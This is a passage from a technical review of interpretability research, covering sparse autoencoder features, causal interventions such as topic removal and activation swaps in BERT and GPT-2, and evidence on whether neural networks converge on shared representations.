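Even a feature that recurs under every seed can depend on how many features the SAE has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared eight GPT-2 SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, to test whether any size gives a complete list of units that can't be divided further.

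To test for completeness, researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. When the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, the insertion usually made its reconstructions worse, because the same information was now counted twice. When it had no similar feature, its reconstructions tended to improve, so it had been missing some information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

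To find out whether features can be divided further, researchers trained another SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE. It represented each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

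The Einstein feature probably arises for the same reason that a single feature for storms in Florida is favoured. A mechanistic topic model built on a small SAE might describe a hurricane article with separate features for storms and for Florida, while one built on a large SAE might use a single feature for both. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task. That is good advice for describing documents, but it does not show which size, if any, matches the units GPT-2 uses.

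### Readable features in untrained networks

Clear descriptions are the main attraction of SAE features, but they are weak evidence that a network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, then used each description to predict whether the feature was active on marked tokens.

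For the largest model, the description scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers. In a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance. A random network gives each word a consistent vector, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. However, later layers of the trained networks had features that responded to a wider range of words, while most features in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore argue that average description scores can't show what training added, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

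Stability is a better test than whether a feature has a convincing description. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had convincing descriptions, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

Mechanistic topic models count features instead of words. If every feature responded to exactly one word, the two counts would be the same, and mLDA would be ordinary LDA. It could then find a readable weather topic even in a network that had never been trained. Running mLDA on the features of a copy of Gemma with random weights would show how much of mLDA's success depends on what Gemma has learned.

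### Labels and what features do

A feature's description can also fit the passages that activate it without capturing its effect on the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with concepts taken from the descriptions of SAE features for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts per task. In the detection task, a method had to recognise whether a text contained a concept, including in hard cases where a key word appeared in another sense. In the steering task, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero.

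Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average hidden state of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. This method also beat SAEs at steering. A direction computed from a small set of labelled examples fitted the concepts better than the SAEs' features did, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own feature descriptions. Zheng and colleagues' high win rates don't contradict this, because their study compared steered text only with unsteered text.

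Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the features were better than their labels. They relabelled SAE features for Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and mainly in those posts. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, SAEs steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

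Their method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and labels, and one of its filters selects for features that affect the output. A mechanistic topic model has to use thousands of labels, including poor ones. Zheng and colleagues found a topic about the Armenian genocide in which one feature was described as "references to Azerbaijani cultural elements, particularly music and instruments". They had a language model compare each description with the rest of the topic and remove those that didn't fit. This makes the topic easier to read, but it may remove a feature that belongs there and was described wrongly, or keep one whose description fits even though the feature does something else in Gemma.

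## Intervention experiments: does the model's output depend on the topic?

A classifier that rates film reviews as positive or negative may give lower ratings to reviews of horror films. It may be responding to the genre, or people who review horror films may use harsher words. Comparing ratings across genres can't separate these explanations, because genre and harsh words go together in the data. A probe can't separate them either, since it would probably find both genre and harsh words in the hidden states. To find out whether the classifier uses genre, a researcher has to change the genre, or the information about it, and see whether the rating changes. It is hard to do this without changing anything else, especially when the thing being changed is a topic.

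### Rewriting, removing and swapping

The most direct intervention is to rewrite the input. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used 2,299 restaurant reviews and human-edited versions of them, 15,089 texts in all. Each edit changed one thing, such as the verdict on the food. The effect of an edit on a sentiment classifier is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions. When GPT-3 wrote the edits, with human edits as examples, its versions predicted these effects almost as well as the best method in the study.

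Changing a text's topic is harder than changing a review's opinion of the food, because removing the weather from an article about a hurricane changes most of the article. LDA's topic shares also add up to one, so lowering the share of weather always raises the share of at least one other topic. *LIBERTy* (2026) avoids editing by specifying how a set of concepts gives rise to a text, having a language model write the text, and then changing one concept and generating the text again. But even a perfect rewrite would show only that the output of the model being studied depends on something in the text, not which hidden states carry it.

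A second kind of intervention keeps the text and removes information from the hidden states. A third swaps hidden states between two inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the swap with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher stores a hidden state from the first prompt and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that hidden state matters for recalling the location. A swap can also be limited to one direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the hidden states for the two inputs, the new state for input $B$ is

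$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

### Training BERT to forget a topic

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) is the study closest to this report's question. It tested whether a sentiment classifier built on BERT depended on topics found by LDA. The data were 10,000 reviews, split evenly between books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and movies, and between positive and negative. The LDA model had 50 topics, the number that gave the highest coherence. The "movies topic" was the one whose average share in movie reviews most exceeded its average share in the other reviews. The topic with the next largest difference served as a control.

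They then trained BERT further on the reviews. Besides BERT's two usual tasks, filling in masked words and judging whether one passage follows another, they added two predictors that read BERT's hidden states. One predicted whether the control topic's share was above its median, and the other did the same for the movies topic. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{passages}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{movies}}.$$

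Because of the minus sign, BERT's weights change to make the movies topic harder to predict, while the predictor for that topic trains as usual. The control term rewards BERT for keeping information about the related topic.

Finally, they trained one sentiment classifier on the original BERT and another on the version that had forgotten the topic. To measure the topic's effect, they added up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities for each review, then averaged these sums over reviews. If one classifier gives a review probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.8 and 0.2, the sum for that review is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

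They ran this on the balanced data and on a version from which they had deleted some reviews to make the movies topic correlate with the label. The correlation was weak (0.127, compared with 0.002 in the balanced data).

| Reviews | Typical share of the movies topic | Effect, balanced data | Effect, topic correlated with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 28.1% | 0.207 | 0.605 |
| DVDs | 22.5% | 0.185 | 0.492 |
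| Books | 1.4% | 0.185 | 0.315 |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.2% | 0.147 | 0.267 |
| Electronics | 0.3% | 0.140 | 0.272 |

The effect was largest on movie reviews in both cases, which Feder and colleagues take as a sign that the method found the right concept. But in the balanced data, the effect differed little between kinds of review. The movies topic is almost absent from electronics reviews, yet forgetting it had two thirds as much effect there as on movie reviews. The effect was the same for book reviews as for DVD reviews, although the topic's share is sixteen times larger in DVD reviews.

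Forgetting the topic may have damaged something that matters for every kind of review. This is a simpler explanation than the classifier using a low share of the movies topic as a sign that a review isn't about a film and treating its words differently, though that could also happen. The movies topic's top ten words were *movie*, *film*, *like*, *movies*, *acting*, *bad*, *watch*, *just*, *plot* and *scenes*. If BERT becomes worse at representing whatever distinguishes texts with these words, it may also become worse at representing negative opinions. The books topic has the same problem, since its list starts with *boring* and includes *slow* and *good*. The control topic did not specifically train BERT to keep sentiment. Adding a second control topic reduced the effect on movie reviews in the balanced data from 0.207 to 0.190, so part of the original effect probably came from related topics.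 Removing opinion words from the vocabulary before fitting LDA would have made the results easier to interpret.

The measure may also inflate small effects. It counts every difference as positive, so chance differences between two separately trained classifiers don't cancel out. And since the second classifier learns from the altered BERT, it can use other cues to make up for the missing topic. The experiment therefore compares classifiers built with and without the topic, and doesn't directly show how the first would behave without its topic information.

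A test of accuracy gives better evidence that the classifier used the topic. The researchers trained classifiers on data where topic and label correlated, then tested them on balanced data, where relying on the topic no longer helps. Accuracy was 58.4 per cent with the original BERT and 74.2 per cent with the BERT trained to forget the topic. A BERT with the same extra training but no forgetting did no better than the original (56.4 per cent). If forgetting had removed sentiment too, accuracy should have fallen towards 50 per cent. The original classifier had evidently relied on something misleading that the intervention removed, most likely the topic or something close to it. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the topic when it is trained on data where the topic predicts the label, but we can infer little from it about the 0.207 in balanced data.

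The researchers had no true value to compare the topic effects with, because nobody could produce the same review with a different topic. For adjectives, they could measure the true effect by deleting every adjective from the reviews, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table", and recording how much the classifier's probabilities changed. The true effect was 0.397, and the forgetting method estimated 0.385. Comparing the classifier's outputs for reviews with many and few adjectives gave only 0.01. So the method can work well, and comparing outputs without intervening can miss almost all of a large effect. But adjectives are single words that a tagger can find, and the control task in that experiment covered all the other parts of speech. The method may not be as accurate for topics, whose words overlap with much else in a text.

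### Topic as a shortcut

Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, looked for an accidental correlation between topic and label. Their BERT classifier distinguishes paragraphs originally written in German from German translations of Spanish with 92 per cent accuracy. The 42,000 paragraphs come from the European Parliament, half of them translations. Earlier work suggested that such classifiers rely partly on place names, because the translations mention Spanish places more often.

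The researchers fitted LDA with between 2 and 500 topics, and BERTopic, which found 207. They assigned each paragraph to its most probable topic and measured each topic's purity, the share of its paragraphs that belong to its majority class. The average purity was between 55 and 62 per cent, depending on the topic model. They call 62 per cent a "topic floor" and recommend using it as the baseline instead of 50 per cent, because a classifier that scores below it might have learned only topic.

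Part of the gap between 50 and 62 per cent is due to chance. With 207 topics of equal size, randomly assigned labels would give about 53 per cent, because every topic has some majority. But 62 per cent isn't a strict upper limit, as the researchers suggest, since a classifier could score higher by using whole topic mixtures or a better division into topics.

Borah and colleagues say that this alignment doesn't prove that BERT uses topic. They also trained BERT to predict the topics, and it reached 83 per cent with two LDA topics and 42 per cent with twenty. This shows how well BERT can learn topics when trained to predict them, but a classifier trained to recognise translations may not have learned them.

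One experiment tested whether a classifier relied on topic by replacing the names of persons, places and organisations with tags. The existing classifier's accuracy fell from 92 to 90 per cent, a measure of how much it relied on names. A new classifier, trained and tested on text without names, reached 89 per cent, a measure of how well a classifier can do without them. Both drops are small, but the software that found the names had missed more than half of them in a test sample, so the real dependence could be larger. Replacing names also removes only part of a topic, since a paragraph about fishing quotas is still about fishing after *Galicia* has become a tag.

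### Decodable but apparently unused

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran the most influential removal experiment, in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's hidden states, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

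Damaging a hidden state in any way may make predictions worse, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94 per cent before any directions were removed.

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
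|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes can identify the ends of phrases clearly more accurately than the 58.5 per cent achieved by always giving the most common answer. Yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (a rank correlation of 0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a general relationship, but the phrase-end result is enough to show that a property can be decodable from a layer without later computation relying on it.

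Removing grammatical relations caused the largest drop in the table and almost destroyed BERT's predictions. But removing 738 random directions as a control did the same, because either removal left only 30 of 768 directions. The result for parts of speech is much more convincing, since the random control did little harm there.

Elazar and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the target word masked, as in BERT's training. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 per cent. BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information, since the intervention came late in the network. Similarly, removing a topic at one layer tests only how later layers use it.

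*Probing via Prompting* used a different kind of removal on GPT-2. For each property, it removed the same number of attention heads, choosing those that mattered most for that property, and measured the increase in GPT-2's loss on WikiText-103. Again, a property's probe accuracy poorly predicted how much the loss increased.

### Removing too much or too little

Removing a topic until no probe can detect it may also remove a lot of other information. In amnesic probing, each round removes as many directions as the property has values, so with twenty topics, ten rounds would remove 200 of BERT's 768 directions.

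Feder and colleagues measured how serious this can be in an experiment with artificial sentences about people's moods. They changed the name and pronouns in sentences such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" to measure the true effect of gender on a mood classifier, and changed only the name to measure the true effect of race.

| Concept | True effect | Estimate from adversarial forgetting | Estimate from repeated removal of directions |
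|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Race | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |

Repeated removal overestimated the effect of race more than fortyfold. The researchers think this may be because it doesn't protect related information, whereas their method trains BERT to keep a control concept. Their method also overestimated both effects, though by much less. If repeated removal overestimated a topic's effect as badly, a researcher could report that a model relies heavily on weather when it hardly uses it.

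The opposite error, concluding that a model doesn't use a topic because removing it had no effect, is easier to overlook. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied amnesic probing to models that judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. As a check, it removed information about the correct answer. Performance hardly changed, even though the models needed that information. Most likely, the hidden states stored it in several ways and the procedure removed only some of them. A researcher who removes the weather topic and sees no effect should therefore confirm that the same procedure harms performance when it removes information the model is known to need.

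Like removal, editing a model's weights can have side effects. Ravfogel and colleagues used a method called MEMIT to edit GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then had the original and edited models continue 500 unrelated openings from Wikipedia sentences, keeping the random choices in the sampling fixed so that any difference had to come from the edit. The continuations still differed by about 10 to 15 per cent in edit distance, which measures how much of one text has to change to produce the other. This was the most precise intervention they tested, but it was only partly successful, since 45.4 per cent of the relevant sentences still put the Louvre in Paris.

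One remedy is to report side effects alongside the intended effect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) does this for edits that replace one concept with another in Llama 3.1 8B. Its main method scored 0.56 for the intended change, but the same edits also made the model give wrong answers to 21 per cent of the questions it had previously got right about a third concept of the same kind, which the edits did not target. Random directions of the same length had much less of the intended effect, so the edits did more than disturb the model. For a weather topic, the equivalent check would measure how much an edit changes predictions in articles about music or football.

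### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Swaps avoid some of this damage because they insert values that the network has computed. But a swap along a single direction can still produce a combination of values that never occurs in practice. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third unit, because the second is always zero and the first is not connected to the output.

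Suppose a researcher swaps along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden states are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, so $v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B = 4/\sqrt{2}$. The new state is

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1),$$

and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the input had been 5. It looks as though the network stores its input along $v$ and uses it from there. In fact the first unit supplied a difference that the network ignores, and the swap turned it into a value for the second unit, which the network never otherwise uses.

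A topic could easily play the role of the first unit. If a language model's hidden states contain the weather share but no later computation uses it, a search for a direction that affects the output could still combine the weather share with an inactive direction that would raise the probability of *storm* if active. Swapping values along the combined direction would then change the output as the researcher expected.

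Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for a direction in one part of layer 8 that would make the model behave as if the two names had changed places. Swapping along this direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, while swapping that whole part of the layer strengthened the preference by 8 per cent. When they removed the portion of the direction not connected to the output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. By contrast, a direction in the layer's full hidden state kept nearly all its effect under the same check, falling from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, so they consider it genuine.

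Researchers disagree about the interpretation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between used and unused directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the three units can make the misleading direction carry the signal. They argue that real networks are different, since the equivalent rotation would have to mix separate components. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that other researchers reject the idea of a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz themselves attribute such results mainly to how researchers choose the direction.

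Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of swapping each perpendicular part of a hidden state approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. So if one part moves the output further than the whole does, the remaining parts must move it back. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along a direction learned from film reviews that differed in sentiment, just before the output, moved the model's preference for "terrible" over "great" three times as far as replacing the entire review. The search method rewarded larger effects, so it found a direction whose influence the rest of the hidden state normally offsets. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole review, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

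They recommend using a swap of the whole hidden state as a reference, because it involves no search. This also applies to topics, but swapping the whole state between a hurricane article and an election article transfers the names, the style and the sentence in progress as well as the topic. The result measures the total effect of that hidden state, so a weather direction with a larger effect is suspect.

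### Graded topics in larger models

No recent study appears to have repeated the topic experiment from *CausaLM* on a current large language model. The closest is the work on mechanistic topic models, which removed topic directions from Gemma 2 9B, but those topics were combinations of Gemma's own features. Newer methods would make a direct test more informative. The *CausaLM* experiment on BERT recorded only whether a topic's share of an article was above the median, so an article with just over the median share of weather counted the same as one entirely about weather.

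*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) describes a method for changing a quantity by degrees. The method finds a small set of directions that predicts the quantity, then moves a vector along them until it matches a chosen value. The researchers tested it on verb bias, the tendency of a verb to go with one sentence structure more than another, and their edits systematically shifted which structures large language models preferred. With topics, a researcher could edit the hidden state so that a probe's estimate of an article's weather share is 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3. If the model uses the share, the probability of *landfall* should rise step by step. A sudden jump at an extreme setting, with garbled text around it, would suggest that the edit had simply pushed the hidden state outside its normal range.

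Such a test should also cover different points in a document. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an intervention meant to make a model answer questions as if they were factual. It worked roughly as expected in an empty context, but after a long conversation about chakras, it had the opposite effect on questions about chakras. Similarly, a direction for weather that raises the probability of *winds* in the first sentence of an article may not raise it in the fortieth, even though LDA assigns the whole article a single weather share.

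## Networks trained on the same data: do they arrive at the same concepts?

Neural networks trained on the same data match fairly well in which inputs they represent as similar, but their individual units match much less, and the same examples can lead two networks to different solutions. This matters to a developer who infers a model's concepts from a topic list, because that inference assumes any capable learner will learn the clear themes in its data. Under this assumption, if hurricanes are a clear theme in WikiText-103, LDA and GPT-2 should learn the same concept of weather. Researchers have tested the assumption mostly on pairs of neural networks, which have much more in common with each other than either has with LDA.

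### Matching units and features

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. For each unit in one network, the researchers looked in the same layer of another network for the unit whose responses to test images correlated most strongly with its own.

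Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17 per cent of the units in the first layer had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 per cent in the third and 92 per cent in the fourth, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth. The good matches in the first layer do little to support the premise, because first layers of image networks typically detect edges, which are very different from a theme like weather.

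A unit without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network has. For example, one network might use six units for human faces and another five, leaving one unpaired. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. On average, 4.7 units were enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The networks had apparently covered the same small subspaces with different units, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found for different autoencoders on one network. In the deeper layers, even sums of all the units predicted poorly. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting had gone wrong.

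Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched SAE features instead of raw units. They ran the same text through two language models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most. Then they compared how the two sets of paired features were arranged. Their main score, SVCCA, finds the linear combinations of each set that correlate best and averages those correlations. The score was 0.70 between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A measure based on the distances between features gave only 0.195 but was still far above chance.

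These scores describe the features most likely to agree. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which one feature was also matched to others. Only about 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs remained.

They also scored groups of features by subject. In Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, which learned from the same text, 46 pairs of features about nature scored 0.50, compared with 0.12 after shuffling. For the 2B models of Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, 51 pairs about nature scored 0.30, compared with 0.11 after shuffling. The 21 pairs about countries scored 0.39 in the Gemma models, compared with 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). So language models seem to share some structure at the level of broad subjects, though how much varies with the subject and the models.

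Newer work trains one set of features for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of features. The shared SAE explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the hidden states on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs.

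Part of the agreement comes from the training. At every step, all four models share the same active features, and the loss rewards using one model's feature strengths to reconstruct another's hidden states. Choosing features jointly can inflate agreement, as an earlier method called SPARC illustrates. Its features correlated across models more strongly than SharedSAE's when the active features were chosen jointly, but less strongly when they were chosen separately for each model. Ognev and colleagues claim only that their method can learn a shared dictionary for the models they tested.

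A model that wasn't used to train the features provides a better test. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), an SAE trained on Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 left 13.2 to 14.5 per cent of the variance in those models' hidden states unexplained, and only 10.6 per cent for a fifth model, OLMo. However, adapters had first translated each model's hidden states into a common space. The result is therefore good evidence that the models' hidden states can be translated into one another, but weaker evidence that the models divide them into the same units.

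### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that neural networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. One reason they give is that the more tasks a representation has to work well for, the fewer suitable representations there are, so models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

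Huh and colleagues draw their main evidence from Wikipedia images and captions. For each of 1,024 pairs, they found the ten images a vision model placed closest to the image and the ten captions a language model placed closest to the caption. The score is the share of pairs that appear on both lists, so four in common gives 0.4. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

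They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which images and text each record every event without losing information. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under their assumptions, the vectors $f(x_a)$ and $f(x_b)$ of two observations then satisfy

$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, the same quantity that NPMI normalises to score the coherence of topics. It takes the same values for images and for text, so both networks arrive at the same similarities.

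This result seems encouraging for topic models, since LDA also works from what occurs together, but the equation fixes only the dot products between vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so one network could have a single unit for weather while another spreads the same information over fifty units. The result also assumes that observations lose no information, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They give the example that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

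### Centered kernel alignment

Studies of convergence often express the agreement between two models as one number. A common choice is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Put one model's hidden states for a set of articles into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other model's into the rows of $Y$, and subtract the average from each column. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that nearly everyone uses the linear version, which is

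$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top} Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top} X\|_F\; \|Y^{\top} Y\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA compares two tables, each listing one model's similarity values for every pair of articles. According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when a model's hidden states are rotated or all multiplied by the same number.

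A small example shows why a high score doesn't establish that two networks share a particular concept. Suppose one network records an article's genre and how much the article is about weather, while another records genre and sport. The three quantities are uncorrelated. Genre has a variance of 9 in both networks, while weather and sport have a variance of 1. After dividing by the number of articles, $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ each have 9 and 1 on the diagonal, and the only nonzero entry of $X^{\top}Y$ is 9. Therefore

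$$\text{CKA} = \frac{9^2}{\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 0.99.$$

The networks look almost identical, yet a probe for weather would work perfectly on one and fail on the other.

A low score can be just as misleading. If both networks record weather with a variance of 1, and each also records something unrelated with a variance of 9, the score is 1/82, or about 0.01, even though anyone could read the weather perfectly from either network. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) similarly derives that irrelevant noise can suppress CKA between otherwise identical representations. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicating features or changing their relative scale can also lower the score.

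### Criticisms of the evidence for convergence

Even unrelated representations can get a fairly high CKA score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance grows with the number of dimensions $d$ relative to the number of inputs $n$. If both models' hidden states consist of independent random numbers with equal variance, the chance score is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or about 0.43 with 768 dimensions and 1,024 inputs. The nearest-neighbour score that Huh and colleagues used has a much lower chance level, 10/1,023 or about 0.01. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep models because they offer more pairs.

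Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the inputs of one model and repeating the whole search, as in the permutation test for clusters. If $\tau$ is the threshold that about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, a score $s$ becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

Before this correction, the CKA between language and vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language models were, and afterwards the correlation was 0.45. The nearest-neighbour score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

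*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links two models share. Agreement on this measure also tended to rise with model capacity after calibration. When the distances had to agree too, the trend weakened at both the local and global scales.

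The lengths of the links matter for a comparison with topics, because two models can connect a set of articles in exactly the same way and still produce different clusters. An algorithm that cuts the longest link might separate hurricanes from snowstorms in one model and storms from everything else in the other.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the evidence about neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of models with the same type of input stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between models with different types of input also remained stable when measured on the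 nearest 1 per cent of the collection, so vision and language models seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

A second experiment, with photographs of objects and long captions, shows how CKA can hide such differences. Three directions of variation carried 80 per cent of CKA's weight. When the researchers kept only those three, the rank correlation between the models' distances was 0.75, but it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models with the same type of input agreed on the additional directions, so these were not just noise. Within categories, six language models ordered the distances between captions almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This agreement is some of the best evidence for the premise about shared data, but those models also share an objective and much of their architecture.

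Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply to another of Koepke and colleagues' findings, that agreement with vision models stops rising for recent language models. For 21 language models, they measured the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and agreement with a vision model. It was only 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. But they used samples of 1,024 items, so they don't answer the objection about finer distinctions. They also found that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other (scores a little above 0.3) than models with the same type of input are (about 0.5).

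All these measures compare how models arrange inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) instead compares how hidden states affect the output. For each word, it finds the direction in the hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. For image classifiers, it does the same for each class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including for words left out of the fitting. This is closer to evidence that models use the same concepts. But the result covers only single words and image classes, so it doesn't show that models share a direction for LDA's weather topic, even if they share one for *storm*.

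*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that no score based on correlations can solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a hidden state occurs when a network reads about storms and also when it reads about sieges. It might represent "storm" and occur in error when the text is about sieges, or it might correctly represent "storm or siege". Two networks with this hidden state would agree perfectly under either interpretation.

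### Two ways to add numbers

Two networks can arrange their inputs the same way but process them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. In both designs they examined closely, the networks learned to place the numbers around circles, with the number $a$ at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$.

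A transformer with ordinary attention used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, the same position as 30 degrees, which is where 1 is. The network performs this addition through identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

which require it to multiply one input by the other. Attention makes such multiplication possible.

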